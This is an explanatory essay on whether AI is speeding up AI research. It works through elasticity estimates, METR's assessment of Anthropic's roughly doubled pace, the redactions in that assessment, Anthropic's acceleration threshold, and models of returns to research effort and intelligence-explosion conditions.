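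The same data can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to pay, and a company responds by using six times as much research compute per employee. This large response gives a σ of about 2.6. But suppose the company's frontier models have also become six times larger. An experiment at that size now costs three times as much relative to pay, and the company still runs the same number per employee. It hasn't replaced any experiments with people despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

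The choice between the two estimates depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the question that also divides Forethought and the skeptics. The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments take most of the compute spending, and it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

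They also point out a problem with the first estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, yet it changed σ enormously. But this check is less informative than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the two were bound to move together. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job postings. The study mainly shows which data are missing, above all how much compute each company has used for experiments each year.

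### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

Estimates of how researcher uplift affects AI progress depend on assumptions about compute, and they differ widely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, doubling the company's overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one observed. Staff had reported about a 4-fold uplift, so the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks about 5-fold would be enough, and reports that the figure is about 8-fold in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

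All three figures refer to the pace of capability progress, but they may not start from the same quantity. Greenblatt's figure and the one for the AI Futures model start from researcher uplift, while Anthropic's starts from its staff poll, which may have measured something else. Greenblatt accepts that there would be little to dispute if Anthropic meant only that progress might double by the time its poll reached 40.

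Greenblatt's calculation has two steps. The first uses a Cobb-Douglas function to convert uplift into research speedup:

research speedup = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With fixed compute, an uplift of four gives a research speedup of about 2.1. The second step allows for the growth of training runs, which continues at its old rate. Greenblatt assumes that better methods produce two thirds of AI progress and larger runs the other third:

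pace of progress = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3.

The fourfold uplift therefore makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of only 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. People who quote 3.5 and 5.3 may therefore differ only in which quantity they want to double.

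Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. It makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labor | Pace of progress with an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, just outside Greenblatt's range. It would also follow from the CES function with equal weights and a σ of about 0.6, which is within the range of estimates from other industries. So the figure isn't absurd, but it implies that compute is a severe bottleneck. With that σ, even unlimited labor could make research only about 2.8 times as fast.

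Anthropic's later statements are hard to reconcile with its own figure. Cotra reports that the company wrote in an early November filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than from growth in compute. If the April conversion was right, the uplift must have grown about tenfold in seven months. It seems more likely that the conversion was too pessimistic or that the poll measured something other than researcher uplift.

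Companies could narrow the range of exponents by publishing how they divide their research budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks for separate shares for people, data, experiment compute and the compute that runs agents. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to its exponent. If experiments cost a company twice as much as its researchers do, the exponent on labor should be about one third, and doubling the pace of progress would take about an eightfold increase in labor productivity.

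### Skills that save compute

Some narrow AI skills let the same chips produce more experimental results, and these skills become more valuable as chips become scarcer. Suppose a team uses 100 units of compute on 100 test runs. Ten runs fail because of bugs and have to start again, and 40 of them test ideas that turn out not to work.

| What agents do | Compute needed for the same results |
|---|---|
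| Nothing | 100 units |
| Catch the ten bugs before the runs start | 90 |
| Also stop the 40 losing runs halfway | 70 |
| Also make the code for every run 25% faster | 56 |

The team now gets about 1.8 times as many results from each unit of compute, as if it had 80% more chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, that alone would make research 1.3 times as fast. It would also raise the CES ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to about 10. A careful estimate of researcher uplift may already include some of this help, so adding it separately could count it twice.

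Today's agents are best suited to catching bugs and speeding up code. An agent can run a tiny version of an experiment for a few minutes, check that the data and settings are what the researcher intended, and look for results that are too good to be true. Faster code will save the most computing power in hastily written experiments, since the main training run is already well optimized.

Stopping bad runs early takes more judgement. OpenAI's agents handle most run-monitoring tasks without help, but a run can be technically healthy and still be testing a bad idea. Some good methods also start slowly. In the example, stopping 40 losing runs halfway saves 20 units of compute, but if the agent also stops the run testing the year's best idea, the team would have been better off finishing all 40. A sensible rule would be to stop a run only when even an unusually strong finish couldn't make it worthwhile.

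Predicting large-scale results from small tests could save far more compute. Whitfill and Wu consider a company that has as much compute for research as for its largest training run. It can run one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments if it can predict the full-size result from runs a thousandth as large. Someone who could make the same predictions from runs a tenth as large would increase the number of experiments as much as ten times the chips would.

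Agents have little chance to practice this skill on frontier runs, which are rare and test all the new methods together. Methods like Mixture of Experts make such predictions harder, because a small test may show almost none of their eventual benefit. A company can create practice material by training models at a series of sizes, hiding the results from the largest ones and having an agent predict them from the rest. Most of those runs would need fairly little computing power, but even the best score would leave some doubt about sizes that nobody has tried.

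## How much faster AI progress has become

New models are improving faster than they used to, at least on tasks with clear answers, as we would expect if narrow skills are speeding up AI research. It is harder to establish how much faster they are improving and how much of the change is due to AI.

### Measuring a change of pace

Analysts usually plot models' scores on a single scale against the models' release dates. They fit one straight line to the older models and another to the newer ones, then compare the slopes. If models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, progress is twice as fast.

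The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such scale. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal models. For such an index, analysts estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. The score rises along an S-shaped curve as the gap grows. Going from 50% to 73% takes as much extra ability as going from 73% to 88%, and going from 97% to 99% takes slightly more. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change a very strong model's estimated ability.

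The answer also depends on where the analyst bends the line. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the scale, gives three results for the data Anthropic had when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026:

| Model at which the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
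| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the last slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. That score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend. In spring 2026, it was unclear whether the pace had changed or one model was unusually good.

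### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, for as many hours as two or three full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of the speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

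Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the team wasn't unanimous. The public figures are:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
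| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The interval around that figure covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter more. For example, the harder the newest benchmarks are compared with the old ones, the more a model must have improved to solve them. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

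METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models would distort the comparison and 1.9 would be the better estimate.

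#### A steeper line or a single jump

Mowshowitz reports that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku, to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate.

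The difference matters because a jump, such as one from introducing a larger class of model, may never happen again, while a steeper line means that something keeps producing gains faster than before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, so the two fits would agree after the first year if the jump was around five points. They would diverge in the second year because the jump adds its points only once.

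dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are other versions of public ones. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests.

### Epoch AI's longer record

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, and coding agents were still too weak to explain them.

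According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for models that don't reason. The best score in September 2024 was about 137, so a steady rise of 14 points a year would bring it to roughly 167 in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is seven points, or about six months, ahead of that trend.

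The last year accounts for nearly all of the lead. The best score in November 2025 was about 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, so the frontier rose by 20 points in a year, or 1.4 times the usual rate. This matches METR's figure for all developers, though possibly by chance. Given the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6, and Epoch AI may have revised the scale as it added benchmarks.

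#### OpenAI's pace

The measures in OpenAI's September report, such as agents' running time and success rates, describe how much work agents do. They can't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. But Epoch AI also scores OpenAI's models, which allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's:

| OpenAI's best model | Date | ECI score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
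| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136 | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | about 12.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 174 | about 23.5 |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which reported that Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. By this measure, OpenAI's models also improved nearly twice as fast in 2026 as before. This trend is very crude because it is based on only three scores, and choosing a different starting model would change it.

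Even so, the comparison helps to test a serious objection to METR's account. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by a similar amount. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning might explain both changes, if Anthropic adopted it later.

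This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't depend on coding agents. But reasoning alone would not explain why OpenAI sped up a second time in 2026, as the scores suggest it did. Something else seems to have happened at both companies that year. AI could have been doing more of the research, but the cause could also be another new training method or a lot of new chips.

### Separating the causes

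Besides using AI, a company can speed up its progress with larger training runs, more experiment compute, more staff or better ideas from people. These can accelerate progress only if they grow faster than before. If training runs triple every year and models gain 15 points every year, that yearly gain already includes the effect of the tripling.

That makes larger training runs fairly easy to rule out. If they used to produce a third of all progress, as in Greenblatt's model, they would have to contribute four times as much as before to double the pace on their own. A company that used to triple its largest run every year would have to make it 81 times larger every year, and growth that fast would be obvious. Quadrupling it every year instead of tripling it would raise the pace by only about 9%. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute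 did not cause the acceleration.

#### Experiment compute

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the chips Anthropic uses to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Suppose AI makes the researchers twice as productive and the company doubles its experiment compute to match. Under Greenblatt's exponents, research then goes twice as fast (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2), and AI deserves 55% of the credit.

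METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that Tadepalli divides that share, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% is unexplained. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace on METR's figure, but about 1.4 times on Tadepalli's.

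The split is based on what a sensible company would do, not on a count of Anthropic's chips. It also assumes that extra chips cost no more than the first ones, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. A company short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers. If each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about two and a half times as expensive, the company would buy far fewer, and AI's share would return to 80%.

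The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. Without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have had fewer ideas to test, and the company might not have bought the extra chips. Someone who wants to know how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI can therefore reasonably count much of the chips' contribution as AI's. But research speedup, meaning faster results with the same computing power, excludes that contribution. If the split is right, Tadepalli's lower figure is the relevant one for that definition.

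#### What the staff said

Anthropic employees disagree about why progress has sped up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. In informal Slack polls in October, staff put their own uplift from AI at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people answered with emoji.

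METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause during 2026. If so, the original causes must have faded while AI made up the difference. That could happen if a new training method brought quick gains and then ran out of easy improvements. But OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 lasted more than a year, so a new method can also sustain fast progress for a long time. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has become the main cause.

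The 80% figure is therefore much less well supported than the acceleration itself, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. AI is plausibly the largest single cause by now, given how much of the work agents do at Anthropic, but the public evidence is also consistent with a share of around half.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. METR could still disclose that a redaction had happened and whether a finding depended on it. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what is missing:

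- key intermediate measures
- estimates of how fast the company's methods are improving
- details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions make those conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is real, because a rival that learned which methods were improving fastest would know where to focus its own research.

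Outsiders can still check part of the result by running benchmarks on Anthropic's public models, and nostalgebraist notes that the change in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index. But they can't test the unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence for a lasting change, and they have almost nothing to check the 80% against. Even the full evidence wouldn't settle everything, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

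METR also disclosed reasons to be careful with its judgement. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR depends on companies for access, which it could lose in the future if it criticizes their redactions. Partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

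Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Anthropic could publish, as a ratio, how much faster its experiment compute has grown since October 2025, without disclosing how many chips it has or what it runs on them. This ratio would help considerably to settle the dispute between Tadepalli and METR.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for its dramatic acceleration threshold. The company must see or expect overall capabilities progressing at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

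A threshold based on pace covers a case missing from Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. A company can meet the two conditions while people still make all the important decisions.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, finds noticeably less confidence in that rating than before, because the best task-based tests could no longer show improvement.

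The private version was less definite about the speedup. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

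METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

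#### Why they can disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, while METR compared the new pace with a 19-month average, which it warns may cover an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the average was 15 points a year but the company had once sustained 18, a pace of 29 points would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best rate, well short of the threshold.

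According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that it did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is different from comparing its current speed with its past speed. If discoveries have become harder to make, research could run at only 1.5 times its old speed and still be twice as fast as it would now be without AI. Research could also run at twice its old speed with little help from AI, if the company had hired well and bought a lot of chips.

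The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR's 80% would clearly satisfy it. Tadepalli's 44% might not, since compute would then explain almost as much of the acceleration as AI does. "Overall capabilities" also covers more than the well-specified tasks that METR measured. On the public evidence, Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that it could reasonably be judged to fall on either side.

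Estimates have mostly risen as evidence arrived. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a figure of at least 1.5 times.

### What the scales leave out

These figures all come mostly from tasks that people can specify clearly and grade reliably. As the earlier tests showed, AI systems do best on this kind of work. An index of such tasks could therefore start to rise twice as fast even if the skills AI still lacks improve no faster than before.

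Suppose that 90% of an index consists of checkable tasks and 10% of open-ended ones. Models used to gain 16 points a year on the checkable tasks and four on the open-ended ones. Now they gain 32 on the checkable tasks and still gain four on the open-ended ones. The index used to rise by 14.8 points a year and now rises by 29.2, so an analyst would report that progress had nearly doubled, even though progress on open-ended tasks had not sped up.

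This may be close to what has happened. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its measures suggest, and it would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. METR likewise says the link between its benchmark results and broader real-world ability is uncertain. Reinforcement learning also favors skills whose results can be checked, so better reinforcement learning methods will improve those skills first.

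It's hard to measure how quickly models are improving at the other skills, because there are few good scales for them. A score of zero, like the one models in effect got for designing evaluations at METR, shows that the skill is missing. But a series of zeros can't show whether models are getting closer to it, let alone whether they are doing so faster. The best models also score too high on many engineering tests for those tests to measure further improvement. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

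The skills in between do seem to be improving. On Anthropic's test of choosing a researcher's next step, Mythos Preview did clearly better than Opus 4.5 had five months earlier. But a comparison of two models can't show whether progress is accelerating. To test that, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The experts' time would make this expensive, and their standards might drift as they got used to better work.

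Revenue is another possible check, because customers pay for useful work rather than benchmark scores. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. He attributes this acceleration largely to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's own rate does. Customers also buy a lot of coding, so revenue has some of the same bias as the benchmarks.

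The bias matters less to whether research has sped up. Anthropic's researchers still had to work for better scores on checkable tasks, and they seem to be getting them about twice as fast. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People still supplied the judgement that the models lacked. If AI is the main cause of the doubling, it achieved this without the missing skills. The doubling gives much less reason to think that models will acquire those skills in half the time.

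## Whether partial automation can keep accelerating research

A company that has doubled its pace of AI progress may never speed up again. Suppose its models used to gain 15 points a year on an ability scale and now gain 30. If later agents help its researchers no more than today's do, the yearly gain will stay at 30 points or shrink. But if each new model speeds up the research behind the next one, the gain might reach 45 points the next year and 80 the year after that. People in the field call a dramatic speedup of this kind an intelligence explosion.

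A one-time speedup can still be large. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI does all of the research, even if progress never accelerates after that.

### Returns to research effort

In the feedback loop, better AI adds to the research workforce, but each discovery leaves harder ones to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, show which effect is stronger. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

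The idea is simplest after full automation, when the whole workforce is AI running on a fixed set of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the workforce. Suppose the company has already done 1,000 researcher-years of work and its AI does another 1,000 in the first year. Doubling the total again takes another 2,000. If *r* is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes one more year. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce has grown only 1.4 times, so the work takes 17 months.

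| *r* | Growth of the workforce per doubling of total research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

For simplicity, the workforce here grows only at the end of each doubling. Progress slows when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that any number of them would fit into three and a half years. That can't happen, because a fixed set of chips can only run so efficiently. At some point *r* must fall below 1, and how far AI gets before then is what matters.

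Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Tadepalli from October 2026, lists the ranges around two of these, along with an older estimate for chess programs:

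| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The most relevant field has the highest estimate, and its range is the only one entirely above 1. However, all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made better methods easier to find.

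Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

Keeping *r* there is a demanding condition. In the simplest version of the model, the pace is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/*r*. For the pace to rise tenfold, software must become about 130 times as efficient if *r* is 1.9, but a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is 1.2, the chips could easily reach their limit before the pace rises that much.

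Chan and colleagues list other possible obstacles: limits on experiment compute and training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time. A large training run can last three months or more. At the tenfold pace, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress during a three-month run, so the new model might be obsolete before it was finished. Companies would have to improve existing models through repeated post-training or make training runs much shorter, and nobody knows how far either approach can go.

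### While people still do part of the work

The calculation of *r* assumes that AI does all the research. As long as some tasks need people, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1 divided by the share of work that only people can do. The table shows this limit, along with the speedup when AI does the rest of the work 10 or 100 times faster than people did.

| Human-only share | AI is 10 times as fast at the rest | AI is 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
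|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If only humans can do 40% of the work, increasing AI's speedup of the rest from 10-fold to 100-fold makes research only 13% faster. If the human-only share is 10%, the same improvement makes research almost 75% faster. Each halving of that share doubles the maximum speedup, so research could in principle keep accelerating without AI ever doing all of it. But AI would have to keep taking over new tasks, as well as getting faster at the ones it already does.

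### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out how fast efficiency and capability both have to improve. Many earlier models add all research labor into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the earlier models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

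Tadepalli instead models research as a continuum of tasks numbered from 0 to 1. The company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running automated ones. AI can do every task up to α and none beyond it. Capability is this share of tasks, α, and efficiency, ν, is how much output a unit of compute produces on them. A model that writes better code with the same compute is more efficient but not more capable.

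Both depend on the level of AI technology, *A*:

1 − α = *A*^(−μ)

ν = *c* × *A*^η

When technology improves by 1%, the human-only share shrinks by about μ% and efficiency rises by about η%. The human-only share gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. Technology itself improves at the rate

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *R* is research output, β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The constants *c* and δ only set the scale. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, and the company divides its people and compute among them so as to get the most research done.

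In this model, progress explodes if and only if two conditions hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

The efficiency condition means that the automated workforce must grow fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. If this condition isn't met, the company has too few automated researchers. Suppose it can run 1,000 of them, and they learn to do all the tasks instead of half. The same 1,000 are then spread over twice as many tasks.

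The capability condition is that the ceiling set by human-only tasks rises fast enough. If it fails, the company has plenty of automated researchers, but they end up waiting for people. The condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because the company can use extra automated work to get more out of each human hour. At σ = 0, human-only shares of 40%, 20% and 10% give ceilings of 2.5, 5 and 10, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the paper's central value, the ceilings are about 10, 62 and 366.

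#### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli tests each condition by converting it into a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the same kind of quantity as *r*. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow down if that figure were below 2.

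The capability return is harder to estimate because no company publishes a list of the research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better methods, which gives a return of 3.45.

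Both central estimates meet their conditions, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, both conditions held in 49% of them. That share depends on which ranges Tadepalli counted as plausible, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, which is more informative. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year, depending on the source. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

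The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Researchers might take an hour to choose which project gets a month of computing time, and agents that can finish much longer coding tasks may still choose badly. METR's tasks also have clear results. If people must keep making some decisions however long the horizon gets, the human-only share will stop shrinking and the capability condition will fail.

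The model also leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold. On the other hand, the model could underestimate the acceleration, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient at one task, although such AI might improve everything else the company does.

### When data on the last tasks is scarce

In Tadepalli's calibration, better methods alone have been halving the human-only share about every seven months. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which automation slows down instead. Doing a task produces data about it, and machines become more productive at a task as they get more data. Machines remain inefficient at tasks with little data, so leaving those tasks to people is cheaper, even when a machine could do them.

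As a result, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power law in time. The difference from steady halving is small at first and then enormous. In this made-up example, the power law makes the share proportional to 1 divided by the number of years:

| Human share of tasks | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Follows the power law | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

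By year 8, the Amdahl ceiling is 320 with steady halving but only 20 with the power law. Someone looking at the first two years couldn't tell which path the company was on.

Data from one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if such links connect all tasks, even through long chains, machines eventually do nearly all of them. But automation can advance quickly in a closely linked core of tasks while other tasks barely change, because data from the core mostly improves the core. Stronger links within the core reduce the incentive to automate anything else.

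AI research also seems to have a core and a periphery. Every coding session leaves a record of what worked, and coding practice probably helps with debugging and monitoring. But decisions about frontier training runs are rare, and even extensive debugging experience may reveal little about which risky project to back.

The comparison is limited because the model describes a whole economy. The slow finish also depends on a fixed amount of capital. When the economy can keep adding machines, growth explodes despite the scarce data. An AI company can also pay experts to produce data instead of waiting for it to appear as a by-product of its work. Farboodi and colleagues find that when tasks are strong complements, a planner would direct more machines to the data-poor tasks than the market does, to build up data on them sooner. A company that benefits from its own data has good reason to do the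 same.

### Coding and research judgement as separate skills

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides research into fewer parts. It predicts when AI will reach milestones ranging from an "Automated Coder", which can do all of a company's coding, to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding and research judgement are separate skills in the model and speed up research in different ways.

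Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and ten of them produce something useful. Once coding is fast enough to keep the chips busy, speeding it up further doesn't increase the number of useful results. If AI then chooses experiments well enough that 30 of them are useful, the same chips produce three times as many useful results. In the AI Futures model, better-than-human judgement drives a second phase of acceleration after AI has automated coding.

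METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the two skills as one, so METR uses the model to predict when automation will arrive but not how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman judgement makes research vastly more efficient, that progress could be faster than the model implies.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because it predicted smaller speedups before that point. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution to this was a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%.

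Lifland and colleagues reran the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In the median one, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also extrapolated several simpler trends, such as Anthropic's automation levels and the uplift its staff reported. Most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

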